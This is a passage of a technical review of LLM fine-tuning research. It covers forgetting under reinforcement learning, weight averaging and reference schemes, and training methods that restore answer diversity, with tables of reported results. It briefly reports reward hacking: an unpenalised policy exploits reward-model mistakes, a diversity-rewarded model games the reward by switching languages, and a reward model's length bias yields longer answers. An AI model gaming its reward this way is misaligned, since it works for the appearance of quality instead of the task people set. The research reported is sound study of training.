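Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each task during training. It compares each task's recent average loss with its earlier average, and measures how much the loss fluctuates. It gives more weight to tasks that are still improving or unstable, and less to tasks the model has already learned. The table shows scores on three of the nine benchmarks. In the run with equal weights, the researchers sampled evenly from all data sources and kept the weights fixed.

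| Training | Marking objects in images (LISA) | Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | University-level questions (MMMU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 39.49 | 25.55 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 33.87 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 31.91 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 29.59 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 34.15 |

On LISA, replay recovered everything that training on reasoning alone had lost. Replay with equal weights also reduced the improvement on MMMU-Pro, and adding a KL penalty reduced it further, but RECAP avoided this loss.

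The forgetting was narrower than Phan and colleagues suggest. Training on reasoning alone raised seven of the nine scores, lowered the score for reading text by about one point, and caused a large loss only on LISA. One of the replayed tasks, finding described objects, is close to what LISA tests. The recovery may therefore come from practising a similar task, whereas any protection from raw pretraining text would be less direct.

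Most of the runs had no KL penalty, and none used the penalty without replay, so the experiment can't settle the disagreement between OpenAI and the Qwen team. Phan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a penalty computed on the current task doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its other skills, a point that also applies to InstructGPT. They mention lost variety as a known problem with verifiable rewards, but their experiments measure accuracy.

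### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

Several recent studies found that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting to begin with, at least compared with SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare models equally skilled at the new task, and tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. Scores hardly changed as the GRPO models improved at the new task, while the SFT models lost older skills as they learned, most sharply when learning mathematics.

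#### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues' proposed explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model has just written (on-policy training), so it can only strengthen behaviour to which the model already gives some probability. SFT trains on answers from other sources, which the model might almost never have written.

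They tested this with a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits as even or odd. The network responds with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even number. Suppose that for one image the starting network gives 60 percent to "4", 20 percent to "2", 10 percent to "8" and 10 percent to odd digits. The closest fully correct policy removes the odd digits and keeps the even ones in the same proportions, which gives 67 percent to "4", 22 percent to "2" and 11 percent to "8". Its KL divergence from the starting network, in the direction that the KL penalty uses, is about 0.1. A policy that always responds "8" is equally correct, but its divergence is 2.3.

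Forgetting, measured on images of clothing, closely followed the KL divergence from the starting network on the digit task. A simple curve relating the two explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For the language models, the figure was 71 percent. SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network's own responses.

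Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and lowers the probability of wrong ones. A further comparison on the science questions tested these two features separately and found that forgetting depended on the source of the answers. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained with wrong answers as negative examples, but with all answers taken from outside the model, behaved like one trained with SFT.

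In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including safety tests. SFT caused larger drops than GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions.

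One of their results fits poorly with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. In one version of SFT, they trained each model on correct answers that it had written itself before training began. These models forgot considerably more than those trained with GRPO. By the argument of Shenfeld and colleagues, they should have forgotten very little, because the answers represent the correct policy closest to the starting model.

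A likely reason is that the models overfit the limited number of answers they saw, and so moved further from the starting model than the data required. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models learned the new task less well. Collecting fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data also reduced forgetting substantially, and takes less compute than sampling throughout training.

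#### Why InstructGPT forgot anyway

These results seem to conflict with InstructGPT, where PPO caused large losses on reading and translation. The type of reward may explain much of the difference. The language-model experiments in both studies gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. Once every attempt at a problem succeeds, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no further training signal from that problem. A reward model can nearly always score one answer slightly above another, so training can keep moving the policy away from where it started. The two studies therefore apply more directly to reasoning models than to RLHF.

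Other evidence on verifiable rewards is mixed. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible losses in instruction following after further reinforcement learning on models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Moonshot found that reinforcement learning on images raised Kimi K2.5's scores on text, for example from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

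*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes models that got worse, within a single run, at training problems they had previously mastered. Its remedy is another form of replay, which returns to mastered problems as training continues.

Forgetting was much worse in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), which uses off-policy reinforcement learning, meaning that training doesn't rely on fresh responses from the current model. The model gradually lost its ability to follow the instructions that the method depended on, and in every run the score eventually fell to zero. Penalising divergence from the initial model prevented this and allowed longer training, but the extra training brought little further improvement. The forgetting fits the view that training on a model's own current responses protects its older skills.

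#### What this implies for variety

Under the theory in *RL's Razor*, training finds the correct policy closest to the starting model, so it should remove errors and keep the original proportions among correct answers. The paper's experiments did not test this prediction about variety.

The proof describes an idealised process that repeatedly reweights the policy's answers by their rewards and then fits the policy to the result. Under the small gradient steps that Sinha and colleagues analysed, the most common correct answer gains on the others instead. Lee and colleagues found that correct solutions used fewer approaches after training, which also suggests that real training differs from the idealised process. Both outcomes give the same accuracy on the new task, and either could leave other skills intact, so the accuracy scores in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* don't show which one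 occurred.

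## What does averaging the weights do?

InstructGPT's running average of the weights probably did little to preserve the variety of its answers, because it consisted mostly of weights from late in training, when the policy had already moved away from its starting point. Researchers have since used averages in ways that affect a model more, such as letting the KL penalty's reference follow the policy or moving the trained weights partway back to their starting values. Most of their experiments measured reward, accuracy or distance from the starting model, none of which is enough to show whether variety changed.

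### InstructGPT's moving average

An exponential moving average (EMA) is a second copy of the weights that follows the policy with a delay. At each step, the software calculates

new average = d × old average + (1 − d) × current weights

The decay rate d is a number below 1. The current weights enter the average with a share of 1 − d, and every later step multiplies that share by d, so older weights count for less. If the average begins as a copy of the starting weights, those weights still make up dⁿ of it after n steps.

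Ouyang and colleagues mention weight averaging in one sentence, which gives a decay rate of 0.992. They don't explain why they averaged the weights, compare the results with training without averaging, or state whether the released models had the averaged weights. The KL penalty used the SFT model as its reference, not the averaged weights.

When d is 0.992, the newest weights make up 0.8 percent of the average. Their share then halves every 86 steps, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.992 ≈ 86. The average lag, d/(1 − d), is 124 steps.

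The paper doesn't specify how often OpenAI updated the average, and how much of the training run this covers depends on that. Training had 500 rounds, each with eight changes to the weights. The table compares the two likely update schedules. Its last row assumes the policy moved in a straight line at a steady speed, and gives the average's final position as a percentage of the policy's total movement.

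| | Once per round | Once per weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of averaging | 500 | 4,000 |
| Half-life, as a share of the run | 17% | 2% |
| Share of starting weights at the end | 1.8% | practically 0 |
| Position on a straight path | 76% | 97% |

On either schedule, the starting weights almost disappear from the average. An average updated once per round would lag noticeably behind a steadily moving policy. But the average doesn't pull the policy back, and in a longer run it would follow the policy just as far from the starting weights.

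Averaging would mainly smooth out fluctuations in the weights near the end of the run. Each update is based on a random sample of prompts and responses, so the weights fluctuate as they move in a general direction. OpenAI kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so these fluctuations would not have shrunk towards the end. If the fluctuations were independent from one step to the next, averaging would reduce them to about 6 percent of their size. Successive weights are similar, so the actual reduction would be smaller. Smoothing is a plausible reason for using the average, but this is a guess.

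### Why averaged weights can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually doesn't produce a good network, because corresponding weights may play different roles even if both networks do the same task. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls such averaging fragile because unrelated solutions may lie in incompatible regions of low loss. It averages only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model whose weights have stayed close to the original.

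Models with a shared starting point often have linear mode connectivity, which means that performance stays high along the straight line between their weights. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of averaging in RLHF, relies on this property. Checkpoints from a single run are especially suitable for averaging because they are very similar.

Ramé and colleagues also use an approximation that helps predict how averaging affects a model's answers. When weights change only slightly, the model's outputs change roughly in proportion, so averaging two models' weights has about the same effect as averaging their logits.

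Suppose one checkpoint suggests tea 90 percent of the time and coffee 10 percent, and a later one does the opposite. Averaging their logits gives an even split. If a policy's most common answer keeps changing during training, the averaged model can therefore be more varied than any of its checkpoints. But if both checkpoints suggest tea 90 percent of the time, so does the average. Averaging checkpoints from the end of a run can't bring back an answer that the policy dropped much earlier.

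Averaging can even reduce variety. Suppose one checkpoint answers tea 49.5 percent of the time, coffee 49.5 percent and cocoa 1 percent, and another has the coffee and cocoa percentages swapped. Each has about 2.0 effective choices. The averaged model answers tea 78 percent of the time and coffee and cocoa 11 percent each, which is only 1.6 effective choices. Averaging logits favours answers with a high probability under every checkpoint, and only tea has that here.

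Researchers use averages in RLHF in at least four ways:

- They take the average as the final model and leave training unchanged.
- They use it as a moving reference for the KL penalty.
- They periodically replace the policy with the average and continue training.
- They average the trained weights with the starting weights, which moves the model part of the way back.

### The average as the final model

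Ramé and colleagues ran the closest test to InstructGPT's use of an average, if OpenAI did take the average as its final model. They trained Gemma 7B, an open Google model, on conversation prompts for up to 9,000 steps with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. In some runs, they penalized KL divergence from the fixed SFT model. They then compared the trained policies with moving averages of those policies' weights, using the reward model's score and the KL divergence from the SFT model.

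The averaged models had rewards similar to or higher than those of the policies at the same divergence. This is a reason to release averaged weights, but it doesn't show that they give more varied answers.

Divergence from the starting model is a poor measure of variety. In the earlier drinks example, the starting model suggests coffee, tea and cocoa 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. A policy that always suggests coffee has collapsed completely, to 1 effective choice, and has a divergence of about 0.7. A policy that suggests coffee 11 percent of the time, tea 15 percent and cocoa 74 percent has about the same divergence but 1.7 effective choices.

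Ramé and colleagues also tried a plain average of four checkpoints from one run, taken after 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps. It brought no improvement when they used it as the basis for moving back towards the starting weights. They suggest that the checkpoints were too similar and that averaging needs models from separate runs. This diversity among models is different from diversity among a single model's answers.

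A project may keep several averages for different purposes. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes a recipe with a fixed reference model, a moving average that serves as the "old policy" during training, and separate averages for evaluation. The decay rate for the old policy rises from near zero to 0.4 and stays there. At 0.4, the average lag is two thirds of an update, compared with 124 steps for InstructGPT. Knowing that developers used an EMA is therefore not very informative without knowing its decay rate and purpose.

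### A moving reference for the KL penalty

Some researchers replace the KL penalty's fixed reference with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. The penalty then limits how far the policy can move from its recent average, but not how far it can move from its starting point over the whole of training.

In the drinks example, the reward model slightly prefers tea, and at β = 0.1 the best policy under a fixed reference suggests it 54 percent of the time. Suppose the developers make this policy the new reference and train again with the same β. The reward multiplies the odds for tea a second time, so the best policy now suggests tea 76 percent of the time, as it would with the original reference and β = 0.05. After five rounds, it suggests tea 98.5 percent of the time, equivalent to β = 0.02 with the original reference. An EMA makes the same change gradually. If training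 continues long enough, the policy ends up where it would have gone without a penalty.

Suppose the reward pushes the weights one unit in the same direction at every update, and the penalty pulls them back by 1 percent of their distance from the reference. If the reference is fixed, the policy stops 100 units from it, where the push and the pull balance. If the reference is instead an EMA of the policy's weights with a decay rate of 0.99, the policy settles 50 units ahead of the average, and both keep moving at half a unit per update. After 1,000 updates, the policy is about 525 units from the start.

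*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) derives the general version of this result, using an approximation that holds for small changes, and works out when training becomes unstable. If the penalty pulls the policy back by a fraction c of its lead over the average at each update, the lead settles smoothly when c is at most d, oscillates but still settles when c is between d and 1 + d, and grows without limit when c is above 1 + d. The fraction c depends on the learning rate, on β and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights.

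A moving reference could also make it harder to preserve the balance between equally good answers. If random sampling favours one of two good answers early in training, a fixed reference pulls the policy back towards the original proportions, though often weakly, but a moving reference gradually adopts the new ones, so the pull disappears. This follows from the objective, but the experiments below did not test it.

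#### Reward and distance in WARP

Ramé and colleagues compared fixed and moving references on Gemma 7B. With no KL penalty, reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and they stopped the run. They attribute most of the gain in reward to the model exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With a fixed reference, reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and about −0.46 for β = 0.01.

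With β at 0.1, the moving reference let the policy reach higher rewards but also move further from its starting point. It did about as well as the fixed reference with β = 0.01 at small divergences and better at larger ones. The researchers describe the effect as an automatic relaxation of the penalty, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model at first and later lets it move away, in agreement with the calculation above.

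Slowing the average (d = 0.995 instead of 0.99) or doubling β restrains the model more strongly. Either change slightly improved the trade-off between reward and divergence, but training took longer.

The policy trained with the moving reference showed no clear advantage over Gemma 7B 1.1, a chat model Google had released earlier. In side-by-side comparisons, graders could rate an answer slightly better, better or much better, for scores of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Both models averaged 0.37 against the first Mistral 7B. Against the larger Mixtral model, they scored 0.07 and 0.08, respectively. Google trained version 1.1 separately, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reference.

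#### Accuracy in EMA Policy Gradient

Zhang and Ba tested a moving reference on reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. They made two changes to GRPO's KL penalty. One was to use an EMA as the reference, which takes no extra memory because the software has to store a reference model anyway.

The other change, called Top-k KL, estimates the divergence more precisely. The usual method estimates it only from the tokens that the model samples. Top-k KL also uses the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each step (32 in the recommended version), plus one sampled token to represent the rest.

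In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to answer questions using a search engine. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| WARP's method | 10.6 |
| GRPO | 31.2 |
| GRPO with a moving reference | 34.8 |
| Moving reference and Top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| Moving reference and Top-k forward KL | 42.3 |

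The moving reference accounts for 3.6 of the 11.1 points gained over GRPO. Most of the improvement came from changing how the software calculates the penalty.

A moving reference is evidently not enough to make training work well, since WARP's method also has one and did far worse than ordinary GRPO. Zhang and Ba attribute WARP's result to a difference in the penalty. WARP subtracts the divergence of the whole response from its reward, as InstructGPT did, so the penalty on each token includes the divergence of all the tokens after it. For long chains of reasoning, they recommend calculating the penalty separately at each token.

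In a second experiment, Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average pass@1 on six benchmarks was 43.0 percent before training, 50.3 percent after GRPO and 52.8 percent after their method. The gain over GRPO was larger on the 2024 AIME competition (40.0 to 44.6 percent) than on MATH500 (87.1 to 88.4 percent). It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the moving reference. Zhang and Ba credit both changes together in the abstract, but credit the reference in their account of the experiment.

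Pass@16 was also higher than with GRPO. Zhang and Ba suggest that a moving reference can counteract the fall in pass@k that often accompanies reinforcement learning on reasoning. This result is the most relevant to variety, but pass@1 also rose, and a model can improve on both scores while using fewer methods, as Lee and colleagues' Qwen models did. Counting the distinct approaches among correct solutions would show whether the moving reference preserved them.

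Zhang and Ba measured token entropy during the search training to compare the two directions of the KL penalty. The forward version kept entropy higher than the reverse for most of training. Both runs used a moving reference, so the comparison can't show whether a fixed reference would have kept more or less entropy.

The best setting Zhang and Ba found was a decay rate of 0.99 with one update of the average every ten training steps. This reference moves so slowly that the starting weights still make up 61 percent of it after 500 steps. Ramé and colleagues used the same decay rate but updated the average at every step, which leaves less than 1 percent after 500 steps. Depending on how often it is updated, a moving reference may be almost as restrictive as a fixed one or may soon lose any connection to the starting model. Zhang and Ba's setting also gave higher accuracy than a fixed reference,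 so some movement helped.

#### Win rates in Efficient Exploration at Scale

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a moving reference in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a study of how to train with less human feedback. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts. Instead of human raters, another model, which Google had trained on real human feedback, chose between pairs of responses. The best version of their method needed fewer than 20,000 of these choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

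All the methods the researchers compared penalise divergence from an EMA of the policy, so the gain in efficiency can't have come from the moving reference. The researchers attribute the gain to updating the reward model throughout training and to choosing especially informative pairs of responses.

The penalty is a forward KL, which strongly discourages the policy from giving very low probability to tokens that are still likely under the reference. But the reference is a weight average that follows the policy, so these tokens become less likely under it too, and the protection is temporary.

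A more obvious problem in online RLHF, where the policy and reward model learn together, is that performance tends to fall sharply after some amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that determines how strongly a response is reinforced. They credit the nudge, not the moving reference, with keeping training stable.

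The measure of success was how often the simulated rater preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Both models always chose the most likely token, so these win rates don't measure variety.

### Resetting the policy

Elastic Reset, an older method from *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch et al., 2023), periodically replaces the policy with an exponential moving average (EMA) of its weights, then resets the EMA to the initial model. Training continues from the averaged policy with the same objective. The policy recovers quickly after each reset because the average keeps part of what it learned.

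Setting the EMA back to the initial model limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, which a moving reference does not do. Suppose the decay rate is 0.992, training moves the weights one unit in the same direction at every update, and a reset takes place every 86 updates. The initial weights then make up half of the average at each reset. After several resets, the policy cycles between about 48 units from the start, just after a reset, and about 134 units, just before the next one.

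The limit depends heavily on the interval between resets. With an interval of 500 updates, the initial weights would make up only 1.8 percent of the average, and the policy would settle only when each reset left it about 21,000 units from the start. Few runs would get that far. These numbers are invented to show the effect, and a real policy would not keep moving in one direction at a constant speed.

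Noukhovitch and colleagues judged their method by the trade-off between reward and drift, the ways in which a model gets worse as it optimises a reward. They report the best results to date on a small translation benchmark, and better results than every other method they tried on a film-review task that imitates RLHF. They also trained a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B and describe the chatbot as more capable and better aligned.

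This is evidence that resets can limit damage without giving up reward. Resets might also restore variety, since the initial model usually has more of it, but less drift doesn't prove that they do.

### Moving back towards the starting weights

The most direct way to undo some of the effects of training is to average the final weights with the starting weights:

new weights = (1 − s) × starting weights + s × trained weights

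At s = 1 the model is unchanged, and at s = 0 it is the starting model again. Developers can try many values of s without further training.

If averaging weights has about the same effect as averaging logits, interpolation works like a stronger KL penalty applied after the fact. The ideal policy after RLHF is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Averaging its logits with those of the reference model gives

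π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( s · r(y) / β )

which is the target for a penalty of strength β/s. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses this relation directly. It mixes the logits of the reference model and the trained model at every token, so that users can change the strength of the alignment while the model is writing. For answers of more than one token, this only approximates the result of retraining with a different β.

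The table applies the formula to the drinks example, with a policy trained at β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

| Share of trained weights (s) | Equivalent β | Tea (%) | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 83.9 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 65.8 | 1.99 |
| 0 | Starting model | 30.0 | 2.63 |

Moving 70 percent of the way back to the starting weights nearly doubles the effective number of choices. The average reward also falls, since the model suggests the preferred drink less often. InstructGPT's weight average included at most 1.8 percent of the starting weights. Mixing that share into the fully trained weights here would lower tea's probability only from 98.5 to 98.3 percent.

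In this idealised case, interpolation is more convenient than training with a larger β from the start, but no better. But real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, and Ramé and colleagues found that interpolation could then do better than stopping training earlier.

Ramé and colleagues first trained two policies separately from the same SFT model, with the prompts in a different order. The two sets of weight changes were almost perpendicular. A plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 71 percent as long as either one, so it pulls the model back towards the SFT model. They instead combined the changes with spherical interpolation, which keeps the full length. The combined model had a higher reward than either policy but diverged slightly more from the SFT model.

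They then moved the merged model's weights back towards their starting values, usually with s at 0.3. Divergence fell proportionally more than reward, and the interpolated models had a higher reward than checkpoints from the original runs at the same divergence. Merging more policies first, up to five, gave better results. The gain was much smaller with only one policy, so most of the benefit depended on having separate runs.

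The complete WARP method repeats this process, starting each new round from the interpolated model. Reward kept improving over five rounds, though by less each time, while side-by-side comparison scores stopped improving after the third. The third-round model scored 66.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 7B 1.1. It also led on the other five benchmarks, by 1.2 to 6.4 points. These comparisons don't measure forgetting, which would require the scores of the SFT model that training started from.

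*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), by Yong Lin and colleagues, is mainly about forgetting, the loss of older skills. According to Ramé and colleagues, its method reduces forgetting by merging models, without a moving average during training. OpenAI mixed in pretraining text for the same purpose, so merging is an alternative to that. Lin and colleagues argue that interpolation works partly by increasing "feature diversity". This means the variety of features the network uses internally, which doesn't necessarily make its answers more varied.

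Ramé and colleagues treat a policy's divergence from the SFT model as a sign of how much pretrained knowledge it has forgotten. Their own results show that this measure doesn't capture every difference between policies. At the same divergence, the model from the third round of WARP wrote longer responses than the one from the first round. They attribute this to the reward model's bias toward long responses, and found that subtracting a small amount of reward for each token made responses much shorter.

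Ramé and colleagues also confirm in an appendix that RLHF reduces the diversity of a model's outputs, but their main comparisons of moving references, merged policies and interpolated models use reward and divergence. The theoretical case for restoring variety is clearest for interpolation, because it directly raises the probability of answers that the starting model gave and the trained model dropped. To test this, researchers could sample many answers to the same open-ended prompts at several values of s, and compare their variety and quality with those of answers from a model trained at the equivalent β.

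## Which other changes to training or sampling restore variety?

Several methods restore much of the variety that training removes, and some also improve the answers. They change the training examples, the reward, the penalty, or the sampling method. The evidence is strongest for short answers and weakest for stories, where a model can vary the names and wording but still write the same kind of story every time.

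### Choosing different training pairs

Developers who build DPO's training pairs with a reward model usually sample several answers, then pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only this choice. Their method, DivPO, prefers rare good answers to common poor ones:

1. It samples a set of answers to a prompt and scores each with a reward model.
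2. It puts answers near the top of the range of scores into a good group and those near the bottom into a poor group. A setting called ρ determines the cut-offs. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30 percent, the good group starts at 7 and the poor group ends at 3.
3. It takes the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most typical poor answer as the rejected one.

Suppose a model names a horse Silver Mist in five answers, each scoring 10, and Oolong in one, scoring 9. Ordinary pairing reinforces Silver Mist, but DivPO reinforces Oolong because both names score high enough and Oolong is rarer. At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

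In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked models to generate a random person with a first name, city of birth and job. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. The table shows how many different names, cities and jobs appeared in 10,000 attempts, as an average percentage of the valid answers. The DPO and DivPO models in the table trained on fresh answers throughout.

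| Model | Different values (%) | Valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| DivPO | 54.1 | 99.8 |

DivPO more than doubled the starting model's variety, and the reward model's scores hardly changed. But training and testing used the same single prompt, so this result doesn't show that the variety would extend to other requests.

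A second experiment used 5,000 story titles for training and 1,000 others for testing. For each title, the model had to list five words that could appear in the story. With ρ at 30 percent, DivPO's lists contained 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO's, and their reward scores were 6.4 percent lower.

The gain was much smaller in full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write 16 one-paragraph stories per title from each model's keywords. The stories contained 814 different words with DivPO's keywords, 708 with DPO's and 766 with the original model's own. Some reduction in the gain is unsurprising because common words fill much of any story, but DivPO's advantage over DPO was only 15 percent. Raising ρ to 50 percent increased the count to 921, but the quality score was then below the starting model's.

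### Rewarding answers that differ

Christiano objected that ordinary reward models score one answer at a time and so can't detect repetition. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called DARLING. It samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to identify which of them mean essentially the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

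In their example, two of four jokes about programming depend on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so its multiplier is 2/3, while the other two jokes have a multiplier of 1. If all four have a quality score of 0.9, the rewards are 0.6 for each joke with the repeated pun and 0.9 for each of the others. GRPO reinforces answers with above-average rewards, and the average here is 0.75, so the pun becomes less likely even though its quality score is the same.

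Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chatbot requests. They counted different answers with NoveltyBench, on which GPT-4o averaged 2.88 in ten attempts. The win rate in the table is from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Training | Different answers in ten | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 |
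| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, rewarding varied wording | 3.59 | 53.8 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 |

This is a harder test than the one for MARA, the method that aims to make good answers equally likely, because ordinary GRPO lost far more variety here. DARLING prevented the loss and also had the highest win rate. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of different answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 under GRPO but rose to 4.26 under DARLING.

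Much of DARLING's gain depended on a second change, which was to stop dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. GRPO normally does this, which magnifies tiny differences when all the scores are close. With the division left in, DARLING produced only 3.35 different answers. Removing it from ordinary GRPO raised the number only slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28.

The classifier learned from the same human labels that NoveltyBench uses to decide which answers count as different. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning what such a classifier counts as different. In one example, a user asks for one shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but gave a long explanation each time despite the user's request.

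Rewarding varied wording was less effective than DARLING and easier to exploit. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way sometimes switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for GRPO and 26.9 percent for DARLING. DARLING also had a higher pass@128 than GRPO, at 61.0 percent compared with 53.4 percent.

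When a reward model gives a negative score, a larger multiplier lowers the reward, so multiplying would penalize a poor answer more for being unusual. Li and colleagues also tried putting the two rewards on the same scale and adding them, which gave 5.23 different answers, nearly as many as multiplying.

### Giving one model several roles

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, lets software switch variety on. During training, the same model receives six copies of each request, each with a different role instruction, such as "You are role 3". The role numbers mean nothing at first, but the model learns to answer differently under each one because the reward includes a bonus for answers that differ from those of the other roles.

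The bonus depends on the embedding distance to the closest of the other five answers. If two roles give the same answer, neither receives a bonus, however unusual the other four are. An answer must also pass a quality threshold, which MoDA sets separately for each prompt by scoring five answers from the starting model:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. This excludes clearly bad answers but allows some that are worse than the starting model's average. Further penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

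When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before MoDA training and 40 afterwards. With only six roles, much of that variety must come from differences within each role. Role instructions alone did not produce as much variety, since MoDA's embedding distance was 77 percent higher than the untrained model's with the same instructions. Training for diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but their accuracy fell sharply when the model used the roles.

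Across four sets of open-ended prompts, the average embedding distance was 0.16 for the starting model, 0.27 for DivPO, 0.31 for the better of two DARLING versions and 0.42 for MoDA. MoDA trains directly on embedding distance, so this comparison favours it. In a separate test, which used a classifier to detect whether pairs of answers differed, MoDA was only slightly ahead of DARLING, at 0.482 to 0.477. But DARLING's answers were worse on some tasks, and its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 57.9 percent, while MoDA's rose to 73.2 percent.

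MoDA added little variety when the task was to propose a future scientific paper from a set of earlier ones. The distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly. With written reasoning switched on, MoDA's distance on NoveltyBench tripled to 0.80, but the quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39.

In one printed example, the answers became more varied but showed a new repeated pattern. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The answers from the six roles included that book and five others, but four of the titles contain "night" or "midnight", and one of them, *The Night Fire*, is not a regular entry in such lists.

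Without the role instruction, the model goes back to giving a single ordinary answer, and people who use it that way may still all get the same one. Software could avoid this by assigning each user a random role, which would take no more computation than an ordinary reply.

### Can a different penalty prevent collapse?

Two papers reach different but compatible conclusions about whether a penalty for failing to cover the reference model's answers can prevent collapse under verifiable rewards. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that such penalties preserve variety, while Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that they can fail. The results are compatible because they concern penalties applied under different conditions.

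#### Penalising only what the model has mastered

The method in *The Choice of Divergence* first has the model attempt every training problem eight times. For the Llama model, problems with at least six correct attempts count as mastered. The model then trains on the other problems with ordinary reinforcement learning and no penalty. On the mastered problems, it receives no reward, only a penalty for moving away from the starting model's correct answers.

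With forward KL, this is self-generated replay, similar to InstructGPT's pretraining term but applied to the kind of prompt where the model might lose variety. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. Bird has questions like those the model trained on, and Spider has questions from other sources. Accuracy is for a single answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step.

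| Training | Bird, accuracy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, accuracy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS on mastered problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, reverse and forward KL did about equally well, but forward KL did better on material outside the training set. On six mathematics benchmarks, the average pass rate was 60.4 percent before the database training, 48.5 percent after training with reverse KL and 61.0 percent after training with forward KL. This is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting, but weaker evidence that the direction of the divergence preserves variety in the task being trained.

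When the researchers applied both the reward and the JS penalty to every problem, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6 percent, higher than before training, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4 percent, lower than with GRPO.

#### When the reward outweighs the penalty

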